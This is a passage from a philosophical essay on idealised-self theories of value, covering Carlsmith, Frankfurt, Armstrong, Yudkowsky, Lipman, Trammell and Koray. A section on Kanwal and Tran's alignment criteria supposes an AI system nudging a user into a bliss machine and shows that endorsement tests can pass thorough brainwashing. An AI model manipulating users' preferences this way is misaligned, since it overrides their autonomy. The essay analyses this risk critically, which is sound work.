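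Carlsmith argued that most of the cases that interest idealisers are different. Suppose someone thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. She also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two. Even if she knows all the facts, she has to give up one of these three views. Many people adopt idealising theories because they believe that facts can't settle what anyone should want for its own sake. If they are right, complete information won't settle it for her either.

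Information can also change people without correcting a mistake. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If full information includes reading the novel, her idealised self may be an egoist. She could call this brainwashing, while her converted self would call it insight, and it is hard to settle which of them is right using a theory without independent truths about value. The order in which she reads things may matter too, as with moral arguments.

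A fully informed self might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness, and it warns that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky would put this volition at long distance, because it is so hard to explain to the present person. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being understands something he doesn't or has turned into an alien. He doubts that someone deciding whether to put down a dog should ask what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain.

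Idealisers can add conditions, such as calmness, empathy and freedom from bias. They can also specify how much weight the person should give to simplicity, relative to intuition, when she looks for a reflective equilibrium. But then they have to justify their choices. Scientists can justify preferring simple theories by saying that the truth is often simple, but idealisers can't give that reason if there is no independent truth about value. The natural reason to count a calm judgement for more than an angry one is that the person herself trusts it more.

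### Wanting to want

That answer appeals to the person's present standards, as does a later proposal of Rosati's that Sobel describes. Rosati's proposal counts the desires a person would have under idealised conditions only if that person accepts those conditions as authoritative when sober and aware.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such standards in 1971. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and her wish to be rid of that desire is a second-order one. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures because they have second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He illustrated the difference between a mere second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know how craving feels. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to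 take it. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thought, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own.

This suggests idealising people by strengthening the desires they want to act on and removing those they want to be rid of. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that valuing something is a second-order desire, a desire to desire it. An addict who hates his craving desires the drug but doesn't value it. He may value a sober state of mind even if he doesn't want it now, because he wishes he wanted it.

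Lewis then added that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. His theory therefore combines second-order desires with part of what full-information theorists require. He left open whether everyone would then value the same things.

Gary Watson had already asked, in *Free Agency* (1975), why a second-order desire should take priority over a first-order one, since both are desires. If a smoker wants a cigarette and wants not to want one, her second-order desire is another competitor in the conflict, and its being second-order does not show that it represents her better. She might also have a third-order desire to stop fussing about her habits. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson replied that the identifying would then settle which desire represents her,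 and it is unclear why it has to involve higher-order desires.

Watson instead separated valuing from wanting. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees nothing good in doing it. She objects to the act itself, and can do so without having any opinion about her desires. On this view, a person's standards are judgements about what is worth doing, which may differ from what she most wants. Smith later argued that if all reasons come from desires, nothing explains why a second-order desire should override a stronger first-order one.

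### Harriet's co-worker

Carlsmith tests idealising by present standards with the example of Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. If her idealised self is the person she wishes she were, that self doesn't have this desire. Yudkowsky dealt with Fred's hatred of Steve in much the same way, and most people would welcome the result.

But Harriet's malice and her wish to lose it are both desires, and Carlsmith, like Watson, asks why the wish gets priority. If Harriet instead pitied a co-worker who was about to lose his job, and wished she were too tough to feel pity, giving her wish priority would remove the pity. Anyone who wants to remove the malice but keep the pity is relying on a view about malice and pity, not on the priority of second-order desires. Carlsmith similarly asks why Harriet's desire for consistent values should eliminate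 her other values, since consistency is only one of the things she values.

Harriet's standards may also conflict. She might want to lose all her hostile feelings, but also think that people who never resent anyone get bullied. Like Ana, she may be just as torn about how to settle the conflict. Carlsmith says that asking her to use the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.

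Harriet would decide something in any fully specified situation, but her decision might depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. If it does, idealising her takes more than carrying out a plan for working out her values that her habits of thought already contain. It also takes a judgement about which of her possible decisions follow that plan and which are mistakes.

Carlsmith's remaining objection is that this approach makes present standards immune from error. It uses Harriet's present standards to judge all her other attitudes, but gives her no way to judge the standards themselves. Yet people do find fault with their own standards. Suppose Harriet endorses a way of reflecting that puts great weight on general principles, and then learns that it would lead her to give up her special concern for her own children. She can treat this as a reason to distrust the method rather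 than accept the result.

Other people can choose badly too. Some might prefer a method that fixes their beliefs early and shuts out later evidence. Full information would prevent that, but only by overriding the standards they hold. Carlsmith thinks an idealised self's approval is too easy to get, which counts against replying that these people would choose differently if they were more idealised.

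Both approaches give Harriet a definite starting point, either the facts or the standards she holds today. If she starts from the facts, what she ends up wanting may depend on the order in which she learns them, and she may not care what her informed self wants. If she starts from her own standards, she is more likely to recognise the result as hers. But those standards may not determine a single result, and her accepting them today doesn't show that they are good.

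## Idealising by the standards an idealised self would hold

Harriet might treat her present standards as a first attempt and say that the standards that matter are the ones she would hold if she were wiser. An idealised Harriet would then decide how to idealise Harriet, as well as what Harriet should want. This allows that her present standards may be mistaken. But someone has to idealise her before she can decide anything, and they need a method. If they should use whatever method an idealised Harriet would choose, they would have to idealise her already to find out what that method is.

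The circle doesn't make the proposal empty, because it can still serve as a test. Let I be a method of idealising people, let I(*a*) be the person it makes out of the actual person *a*, and let C(*x*) be the method that person *x* would choose. The test is whether

C(I(*a*)) = I.

A method that passes is self-ratifying, since the person it produces approves of it. Hypnosis would fail if it made Harriet value unaided reflection above everything else, because she would then choose unaided reflection over hypnosis. Tom's methods fail too, because he chooses lists when he goes by gut feeling and gut feeling when he uses lists. The problem is that many methods could pass.

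### Approval is easy to get

Carlsmith imagines a machine that gives people intense bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good, because their brains register it as a very strong reward. The process differs only in degree from the way people come to love travel or good food.

Suppose Ben currently cares more about his friends than about pleasure, and wonders how to idealise himself. If he spends a year in the machine, he will come out believing that nobody should decide what matters until they have tried the machine. If he spends the year arguing with his friends instead, he will recommend arguing with friends. Both methods are self-ratifying, so the test gives Ben no way to choose between them.

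Carlsmith's argument against relying on the test can be set out in steps:

1. If self-ratification gives an idealisation its authority, then a person has reason to accept the result of any self-ratifying idealisation.
2. For almost any set of values, some process would give her those values and also make her approve of the process.
3. So if self-ratification gives an idealisation its authority, she has reason to accept almost any set of values.
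4. She does not have reason to accept almost any set of values.
5. So self-ratification does not give an idealisation its authority.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Carlsmith supports it by pointing out that people with new values have a motive to approve of whatever produced those values, since it showed them what they now think is worth pursuing. That motive doesn't always lead to approval. A man whose hypnotist cured him of drinking without his consent may be glad to be sober and still think that nobody should treat people that way. But the premise requires only that a sufficiently skilled hypnotist could change his views about consent along with his views about drink. It would be false if people's standards for judging methods were almost impossible to change, whatever anyone did to their brains, and there is little reason to believe that.

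One repair is to require approval from both the actual person and the idealised one. This would rule out brainwashing of unwilling victims but not of willing ones, such as someone who cheerfully agrees to look at the spinning pixels that will hijack his brain. The actual person would also have a veto, so faults in her present standards could lead her to reject their correction. Carlsmith considers mixing actual and idealised standards in some other proportion, but he can't see which mixture would be right, or why.

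### Checking the checkers

Perhaps the idealised self would have authority if each step towards it were checked. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, where each step they take must be one that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a third team to check the second. If every step needs a ten-step check, a ten-step argument needs 10 checks at the first level, 100 at the second, 1,000 at the third, and so on without end.

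In ordinary life, stopping an inquiry early is harmless. An engineer checks her design for a bridge only twice, because a third check would cost more than it is likely to save. Whether the bridge stands doesn't depend on what she concludes. But Carlsmith's copies, like Enoch's idealisers, have no such independent truth to get right. If a longer process would overturn the copies' conclusion, that conclusion seems mistaken. But it is mistaken only in that it disagrees with the result of the longer process, which a still longer one might overturn.

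A natural way out is to stop when further checking would change nothing.

### Stopping too soon

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Stuart Armstrong argued that a process with this stopping rule is likely to stop too soon. He saw the same pattern in AIs that rewrite their own goals, in AIs that build successors unlike themselves, and in reflective equilibrium. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when she no longer wants to change her morality or her standards for revising it. She starts from her original values, but they aren't part of the stopping rule. Even if the process goes badly, the result will be stable, and no one can infer anything else about it.

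Mistakes make a bad ending more likely. In Armstrong's example, someone tries to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom, which takes long and careful balancing. If at any point she drops one of the values, the conflict disappears and she can stop. Nothing then prompts her to take that value up again, just as nothing prompted Ana to restore her principle about promises after she dropped it.

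The argument depends on how rarely lost values return. Suppose each round of revision has a 1% chance of removing a particular value by mistake. If lost values never return, the value has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. But if a lost value had a 10% chance of returning in each round, the person would hold it about 91% of the time in the long run (0.10 ÷ 0.11). Armstrong gives no figures and relies on the observation that people easily fall into such traps, for instance by becoming so enamoured of an imagined future that they forget their objections to it.

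He lists four kinds of remedy:

- reduce the errors made along the way;
- specify most of the right values in advance;
- keep the process close to its starting point;
- work out what bad end states have in common, and avoid them.

All four are reasonable advice for an engineer, but someone idealising herself by her own standards will find them harder to use. To reduce errors, she has to know which changes are errors, but afterwards a value she dropped by mistake looks much like one she dropped for a good reason. If she could specify the right values in advance, she would hardly need idealising. If the Americans of 1800 had stayed close to their starting values, they would never have accepted interracial marriage. To avoid bad end states, she needs a description of what counts as bad that the process isn't allowed to revise.

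One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested forbidding any revision that makes a person's morality simpler, so that it would develop like a body of law rather than like the Ten Commandments. Armstrong recalled proposing something similar. The rule would stop people from resolving a conflict between values by discarding one. But another commenter pointed out that people also make their morality simpler when they give up having different moral rules for different races.

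Another objection was that self-consistency is only a condition any acceptable AI design has to meet, not a goal anyone had proposed, and that designers can look for a fixed point without revising a design repeatedly. This is fair, and it limits Armstrong's argument to step-by-step processes such as Yudkowsky's. But if many states meet the condition, designers who find them another way still have to choose one.

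Other commenters questioned whether the process should reach a final state at all. Kaj Sotala argued that values adapt to circumstances, so societies will keep changing theirs for as long as they develop. He suggested asking what kind of change people would like instead of what final state they would like. Another commenter wondered whether any system of values is both stable and good, given how badly human attempts at complete consistency have turned out. If no such system exists, a person has no finished ideal version and needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones as they happen.

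The most practical suggestion was to run the process several times in parallel, as engineers do with unreliable components. If two independent runs each have a 30% chance of losing a value, there is only a 9% chance that both will lose it and leave no disagreement to notice. This works well for random accidents, but copies with the same weakness will tend to make the same mistake. Two runs may also disagree when neither has made a mistake, because they considered the arguments in a different order.

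### The Anti-Inductors and the Pebblesorters

A bad starting assumption can survive idealisation even if nothing goes wrong in the process. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of a Bayesian, who starts with prior probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. She would want any copy of herself to start with the same priors. Suppose her priors lead her to give her savings to anyone who promises a large enough reward, however implausible the promise. As she learns more, she will correct a false belief about gravity, but she might keep giving her savings away.

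In *No License To Be Human* (2008), Yudkowsky took this worry to its extreme. He described himself as a "self-renormalizing moral system", but denied that being one makes anybody right. Accuracy implies consistency, but not the reverse. If five people explore a city and draw accurate maps, their maps will agree, but so will five maps made by one person who draws the first from imagination and copies it four times.

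His Anti-Inductors expect the future to be unlike the past. After eight heads in a row, an ordinary reasoner who knows nothing about the coin might put the chance of another head at 9 in 10, while an Anti-Inductor might put it at 1 in 10. If friends point out that this way of thinking has always failed, the Anti-Inductors reply that it is therefore due to succeed. Their method is a fixed point because, by its own standards, every failure is a reason to keep it.

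The Pebblesorters, another of Yudkowsky's inventions, devote their lives to making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters have no general idea of a prime and argue about individual heaps instead. If someone defends a heap of 91, a critic can lay a row of 13 pebbles at right angles to a row of 7, and the defender will see the mistake. Suppose someone now shows them a mathematical test for primes, and they recognise it with relief as what they had been looking for. Their way of deciding is now coherent, and they approve of it.

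Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't make scattering a heap of 91 *right*. He also doesn't think the Pebblesorters disagree with humans about morality, because they are talking about prime numbers while humans are talking about things like saving lives and making people happy. He refused to call the human standard "h-right" because that would suggest that something is right because humans approve of it.

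Yudkowsky also compares himself to a formal system. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Adding the claim that these axioms are sound produces a system that can prove more than the axioms alone. But a system that includes the claim that it is *itself* sound is inconsistent and can prove anything, by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky hopes to resemble the first kind of system, with its trust limited to particular axioms. He trusts induction, and uses it to examine itself, but he tries not to trust a conclusion merely because it is his. People aren't formal systems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests what is wrong with treating self-approval as proof.

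### Starting well enough

If self-approval proves nothing, Yudkowsky needs another reason to trust his own self-correction. He answers that self-correction works for minds that start out well enough. Humans began with crude instincts for induction and simple explanations, but these were good enough that humans could use them to improve those same instincts. A mind that started out completely wrong would have nothing to correct itself with. He then asks who decides whether he started well, and admits that he does, by reflecting on it. The Anti-Inductors could say the same about themselves, and he replies that they are wrong and he is right.

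This is more defensible than it sounds. If self-correction works only from a good start, the Anti-Inductors' sincere belief that they had one doesn't help them. Their mistake also loses them money whenever they bet on biased coins, however they argue, and their neighbours can see this even if the Anti-Inductors can't.

However, people can't easily test whether they meet Yudkowsky's condition for success, because anyone who judges their own starting point by their own standards is likely to pass. For factual reasoning, the lost bets provide some outside evidence. Harriet needs help with values, where it is much less clear what would count as losing a bet. Yudkowsky himself says that humanity's interest in happiness looks like a gift only to those who already care about such things. One commenter on his essay asked whether the gift of induction is also a gift only from the inside.

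A good start isn't sufficient either. Ana began with two sensible rules and two decent commitments, and could still end up in one of two places. Someone who starts well can also lose a value by accident, as Armstrong described.

### Hoping for agreement, or doing without it

Another reply is that the circle may not matter in practice. At some point, more time, copies and levels of checking may no longer change the answer. Most reasonable methods may also lead to much the same answer, so that Harriet doesn't need to choose between them. Theorems give conditions under which some processes have a fixed point, but whether human reflection meets them depends on what people are like. Carlsmith agrees that convergence would be convenient but doesn't claim to know whether it would happen.

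Agreement could also have a bad cause. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every idealised version of him as they approach full information, whatever precautions they take. They would then all agree, but he might still want to say that something had gone wrong with all of them.

Alternatively, Harriet could tolerate some indeterminacy, as Yudkowsky did in 2004 when he allowed for several acceptable end states. Many useful words are vague. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. Similarly, Carlsmith suspects that few, if any, of his plausible idealised selves want to spend their lives eating bricks, and that none approves of torturing cats. If so, it would be a mistake for him to do these things, however much those selves disagree about the rest.

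This is a modest and sensible position, but its firmest answers are to questions almost everyone can already settle without an idealised self, such as whether to eat bricks. It also depends on which idealisations count as "plausible". Someone could brainwash Carlsmith into torturing cats and approving of it, so he has to exclude that version of himself before the rest can agree. To do so, he needs some way of telling a good idealisation from a bad one, which is what he was looking for in the first place.

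### Leaving some of it to choice

Carlsmith thinks that an agent who always defers to an idealised self has misunderstood her position. Suppose she believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information and asks what to do. She should do whatever she would do in exactly this situation, but she would do whatever she thinks she should. She is waiting for an answer that only she can give. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to create a standard instead of looking for one to obey.

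On this view, idealised selves are only advisers. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in time and space and see other people's lives vividly, but who is no cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, but would trust it less and less if it founded a civilisation and began building minds he couldn't understand. A friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every method of idealising led to it.

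The drawback is that idealising then has authority only if the person grants it. If Harriet can reject any verdict, it is hard to say how she could choose wrongly, yet such choices feel as though they could be terrible mistakes. Carlsmith thinks they differ from picking at random, because the person choosing isn't indifferent, but he admits he can't fully explain the difference.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor considers what this would mean for someone planning to reflect. He imagines an ideal setting, such as a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent and supposedly neutral AI adviser. The person could run simulations of herself to see, for example, whether she would hold different values if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. She also needs a strategy for reflecting there. She could be conservative and protect some of her existing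 convictions while she explores, or be open-minded and learn as much as she can without favouring any view. Gloor thinks most people should avoid both extremes.

An open-minded strategy has to become more conservative eventually, or it will never produce an answer. If there were an independent moral truth, the person reflecting should form her convictions once she could see it. Gloor doubts that there is one, and without it he sees no obviously correct time to form them. Waiting isn't neutral, because she has to make judgements to set up the process. If she reflects alone, loneliness may affect her conclusions, and if she invites friends, their views will affect them. With the outside world on pause, there is no poverty or illness to respond to, so she may be less likely to devote herself to relieving suffering. She could also get lost in pleasant simulations for centuries. Gloor suggests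 that she may have better judgement about some ordinary moral questions than about how to design a series of experiments on copies of herself.

If someone would reach very different values in different runs, Gloor calls her values "under-defined". He thinks this needn't trouble her if she understands it and wouldn't change her approach because of it. Similarly, someone who wants to get fit can train for marathons while knowing that a sprinter means something else by fitness. Someone with a settled conviction could lose something she cares about by reflecting further, whereas there is little to lose for someone undecided between several moral views. This advice is useful for people with good convictions, but it would also protect the convictions of Brandt's believer in random killing. Gloor's warning against extremes would still give him some reason to keep listening to other views.

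On the philosopher Sharon Street's view, less depends on choice and more on the judgements a person happens to start with. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her 2008 definition of constructivism about reasons. On this view, something is a reason for Harriet to act if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Street derives the rules of scrutiny from what it takes to judge that one has a reason at all, so no idealised Harriet has to approve the method. Suppose Harriet says she has a decisive reason to be in Glasgow tonight and knows that the last train is the only way to get there. If she denies having any reason to catch it, she hasn't really made the first judgement.

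This breaks the circle and avoids giving Harriet's views about method automatic priority over her other views. But the rules are undemanding. Street accepts that they allow for an ideally coherent Caligula, who values other people's suffering and therefore has reason to torture them. The rules also don't settle what Ana should give up. Other constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to moral requirements. That would rule out Caligula, but Street denies that reasoning alone creates this commitment.

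### Judging a change by where it ends

Harriet can decide for herself which advisers to trust. People who design AI systems need a test that they can apply to someone else, because their systems influence what users come to want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several such tests. They represent a person's preferences at time *t* as θₜ, which changes as she interacts with the system, and judge the whole course of the interaction, τ, up to a final time T. Their condition of "reflective endorsement" is

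D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. She counts as dissatisfied if she would have preferred some readily available alternative.

This condition doesn't rule out brainwashing. Suppose an AI system nudges Ben into the bliss machine for a year. The year was wonderful by his final preferences, so D is close to zero and the system passes. If the brainwashing had been incomplete and Ben had come out still missing his friends, he would have regretted the year and the system might have failed. The system is therefore more likely to pass if it brainwashes him thoroughly.

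Kanwal and Tran also want a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values to support one another, but a successful brainwasher can arrange that. They also require that the system not increase her factual errors. That would exclude brainwashing by lies, but not the machine or Carlsmith's novel that makes its readers egoists. They want the system to keep her options open, too, when it is unsure what she wants. That might delay the machine, but it would offer less protection once the system was confident of Ben's new preferences.

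The condition that protects Ben most is "bounded influence", which limits the gap between his expected preferences under the system and those he would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents how much he cares about his friends. It would stay at 0.8 without the system, but the system lowers it by 0.05 a month, to 0.2 after a year. If the designers allow a gap of at most 0.3, the system breaks the limit in the seventh month, however happy Ben is by then. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at any time. They add a second limit on the total of these gaps over the whole period.

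This is a version of Armstrong's advice to stay close to the start, and it has the same drawback. A system that persuaded a violent man to become gentle might break the limit too. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. They also accept that designers need further moral commitments to decide which changes are improvements.

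They mention that designers could require endorsement throughout a period instead of only at its end. If the period began before Ben entered the machine, his earlier self could object, and the system would then fail the requirement. Any education whose value he couldn't see until he had received it would also fail.

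## Theorems on choosing how to choose

Harriet needs a method for choosing a method. Economists have faced the same problem when modelling people for whom thinking takes effort, and when studying constitutions that include rules for changing their own rules. Their theorems give exact conditions under which a method would still be chosen if it were used to choose among methods.

### Deciding how to decide

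Imagine someone can take either $100 or an offer that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number and knows what a prime is, so in a sense she has all the information she needs, but she can't easily work out the answer. She could test the number on her laptop, but she isn't sure the laptop is fast enough. She could buy a book that compares tests for primes, but she isn't sure it is worth the price. Each way of reducing her uncertainty gives her another option to be uncertain about.

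Economists who model the effort of thinking often assume that people use whichever decision procedure is best after allowing for that effort. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, pointed out that this looks inconsistent. If people can't find the best action because finding it is hard, they may not find the best procedure either. Adding a procedure for choosing procedures raises the same problem at the next level.

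Lipman's solution is to build a complete list of the person's options. Let D₀ be the actions themselves, and S₀ everything she is unsure about when she compares them. For any body of uncertainty S, let D(S) be the actions together with every procedure for investigating S before acting. Then D₁ = D(S₀) includes testing the number on her laptop. S₁ adds her uncertainty about those procedures, such as how long the laptop will take, and D₂ = D(S₁) includes reading the book first. The list is complete at a stage α if

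D_α = D(S_α).

At that stage, the list already includes every way of reducing her uncertainty, and S_α covers her uncertainty about everything on the list. Lipman argues that she will then choose whatever looks best to her. She may be badly wrong, but we can now assume without inconsistency that a person of limited rationality chooses the "best" procedure, because "best" means best as she sees it.

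Stages 0, 1, 2 and so on are not usually enough to complete the list. Consider a procedure that investigates something from level 0, then something new from level 1, then from level 2, without end. It is not in D₀, D₁ or any later finite stage, but it becomes an option once all those levels are in place. Lipman therefore continues the series past the finite stages, using the infinite numbers that mathematicians call ordinals. He proves that a stage α with no stage immediately before it is a fixed point if, for every procedure *d* in D(S_α),

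cf(α) > max(ξ, #H_d).

Here #H_d counts the partial histories (sequences of computations and results) that *d* could generate, and ξ limits how many levels a single computation can draw on. The cofinality cf(α) is the length of the shortest rising series of earlier stages that has α as its limit. If that series is longer than any procedure can use, no procedure can draw on levels all the way up to α, so every procedure was already available at some earlier stage. Lipman also proves an upper bound on #H_d. For any bound, some ordinal has a larger cofinality, so a fixed point always exists.

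The finite stages are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results, each procedure has a limited number of steps, and ξ is finite. These conditions seem to fit a person with an ordinary computer and a few hours to use it. If there were no limit on what a computation could use, there would be no fixed point. For every set of possibilities, some computation would test whether the truth lies in that set. Since there are always more sets of possibilities than possibilities, she would have more computations to choose from than there are possibilities in any description of her uncertainty.

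Lipman's theorem proves that a complete list exists but doesn't show how to construct it. It takes the person's first impressions as given, and the economist works through the series instead of her. No procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some doubt always remains. She also has the same aim, making money, at every level. Lipman's fixed point is a complete set of options, not a procedure that survives its own standards. Harriet could have a complete list and still not know which standard to use in choosing from it.

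### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Moral philosophers face a version of the regress in which the standards are also in doubt. Suppose Nina discovers that a colleague has been padding his expenses. She finds two moral theories equally plausible. Reporting him has a value of 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, while a quiet word with him has a value of ⅓ on both. Nina might judge each act by its average value or, more cautiously, by the midpoint between its average and its worst value. She is undecided between these two views, and equally undecided about how to resolve that.

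In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) considers the objection that it is arbitrary to allow for a person's uncertainty at one level and ignore it at the next. He replies that the objection would count equally against ordinary decision theory, which allows for uncertainty about facts but not about decision theory. He also thinks the regress often has a natural end, because the views a person takes seriously may all recommend the same act.

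In 2021, the economist Philip Trammell proved that under certain conditions the regress leads to a single answer even if the views never quite agree. Nina's case, adapted from one of his examples, meets those conditions. At the first level, reporting is worth ½ on the averaging view and ¼ on the cautious view. She then applies the same two views to those two numbers. Their average is ⅜, and the midpoint between that and the worse of the two numbers is 5/16. Each further round cuts the gap to a quarter of its size:

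| Level | Averaging view | Cautious view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.3750 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3281 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.3359 | 0.3320 | 0.0039 |

Both columns approach ⅓, so reporting is worth exactly as much as a quiet word, but Nina would not discover this after any finite number of rounds. If the quiet word had been worth 0.33, four rounds would have been enough to show that reporting was better.

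Trammell's theorem applies to any finite set of acts, under these conditions:

- Nina takes only finitely many views seriously, and each of them gives every act a value, on a scale they all share.
- Each view is continuous, so a small change in the values she puts in makes only a small change in the value that comes out.
- The same view is correct at every level.
- If the values at some level run from *m* to *M*, with *m* < *M*, the act's final value *v* satisfies *m* < *v* < *M*. Trammell calls this the Dominance Principle.

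The last condition is the most important. It requires every view Nina takes seriously to give a value strictly inside the previous range, so the range keeps shrinking. Continuity stops it from settling at a width greater than zero. If the second or third condition fails, the range may not narrow to a single value at the finite levels, but Trammell can continue past them, as Lipman did, and still reach one.

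If dominance fails, a view that Nina hardly believes can end up determining her choice. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. Nina is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in judging acts by their worst case. The worst-case view gives the act 0 at every level, so averaging gives it 0.99 at the first level, 0.99² at the second and 0.99ᵏ at level *k*. By level 917, this is less than 0.0001, and an act certain to be worth 0.0001 looks better. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive, but he can't entirely rule out such "stubborn" views. If Nina also gives some weight to judging acts by their best case, the range of values never shrinks.

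The shared scale matters too. In an example of MacAskill's, Sophie is 18/23 confident in a risk-neutral view, on which option A beats option B by 1, and 5/23 confident in a risk-averse view, on which B beats A by 4. The risk-neutral view averages these margins, which favours B by 20/23 to 18/23. The risk-averse view takes their square roots before averaging, which favours A by 18/23 to 10/23. So at the next level the risk-neutral view favours B by 2/23, and the risk-averse view favours A by 8/23, which is still four times as much. If Sophie rescales these margins to 1 and 4, she faces her original problem with A and B exchanged, and the verdict flips at every level.

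MacAskill accepts that in such a case there is no fact about which option is more rational. Trammell replies that Sophie is not allowed to rescale at each level, because all the views have to measure the same thing. He also thinks the square-root view is incoherent as it stands, because its verdicts depend on the choice of units. A value of 4 has a square root of 2, but in units four times as large the value is 1 and its square root is also 1.

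Even with a shared scale, the order in which Nina handles her uncertainties can matter when she is unsure of both the facts and morality. Suppose she judges acts by their second-lowest possible value. Across three possible states of the facts, one act is worth 1, 4 and 4 on one moral theory, 2, 4 and 4 on another, and 4 in every state on a third. Another act is always worth 3. If she applies her rule to all nine values together, the first act scores 2 and loses. If she first applies it to the states of the facts under each theory, the first act scores 4 under all three and wins. Trammell uses a case of this kind to show that his theorem doesn't settle which order is right.

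This theorem comes closest to making an idealisation well-defined, since it gives conditions under which there is exactly one answer. But Nina has to accept the Dominance Principle without applying her doubts to it, and Trammell grants that people may rarely be so certain. Other philosophers stop the regress by holding that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe, which also exempts that norm from revision. Ana couldn't use the theorem, because her two rules don't give her any values to average.

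### Voting rules that elect themselves

A group can use its voting rule to decide whether to keep that rule. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems*, asked which rules would win such a vote. He assumed that people care only about which option a rule would choose, so their rankings of the options also determine their rankings of the rules. Let R be everyone's rankings of the options, and R\* the rankings of a finite set of rules that follow from them, with ties broken in some way. A rule F is self-selective if

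F(R\*) = F.

F is *universally* self-selective if, for every R and every finite set of rivals, at least one way of breaking ties makes this true.

Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, show how a familiar voting rule can fail to choose itself. Suppose three friends are choosing among five restaurants, *a* to *e*. Two rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. They use the Borda count, which gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, and so on down to 0. Restaurant *b* wins with 9 points to *a*'s 8. Then someone suggests letting the first friend decide, who would choose *a*. Two of the three friends prefer *a* to *b*, so they prefer this dictatorship to the Borda count. If the friends use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, it selects the dictatorship, because with only two options it is the same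 as a majority vote.

Koray's theorem concerns rules that are unanimous (an option everyone ranks first wins) and neutral (the rule treats all options alike). Such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person's favourite always wins.

The restaurant example suggests why. Choosing between the Borda count and the dictator amounts to choosing between *b* and *a* with the other three restaurants removed. A rule that always selects itself in such comparisons must make the same choice after losing options are removed. Koray proves that a universally self-selective rule never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers, and that its choice between two options doesn't depend on how people rank the rest. By Arrow's theorem, only dictatorships meet both conditions when there are three or more options.

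In a single election, by contrast, it can be too easy for a rule to elect itself. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters and four options:

- Four voters rank them *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*.
- Four rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*.
- Five rank them *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*.
- Six rank them *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*.

Plurality rule elects *d*, which has the most first places. A run-off between the top two elects *c*, the Borda count elects *a*, and Condorcet's rule elects *b*, which beats each of the others head to head. If the voters then choose among these four rules, they rank them in the same order as the options they elect. Each rule therefore elects itself, and the voters learn nothing from this about which to use.

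Koray and Slinko consider the universal test too strong, because a rule has to win even against absurd rivals that no society would consider. If a constitution excludes rules that can choose an option when everyone prefers another, some non-dictatorial rules can pass. Limiting the number of rivals doesn't help. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) shows that a neutral rule that wins against each rival alone also wins against every larger set, so Koray's result still holds when a rule faces one rival at a time. If some option always beats every other head to head, the rule that picks it is the only unanimous, neutral rule that treats all voters alike and passes the test, but the three versions of Maya who voted on her career had no such option.

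### How many votes should a change need?

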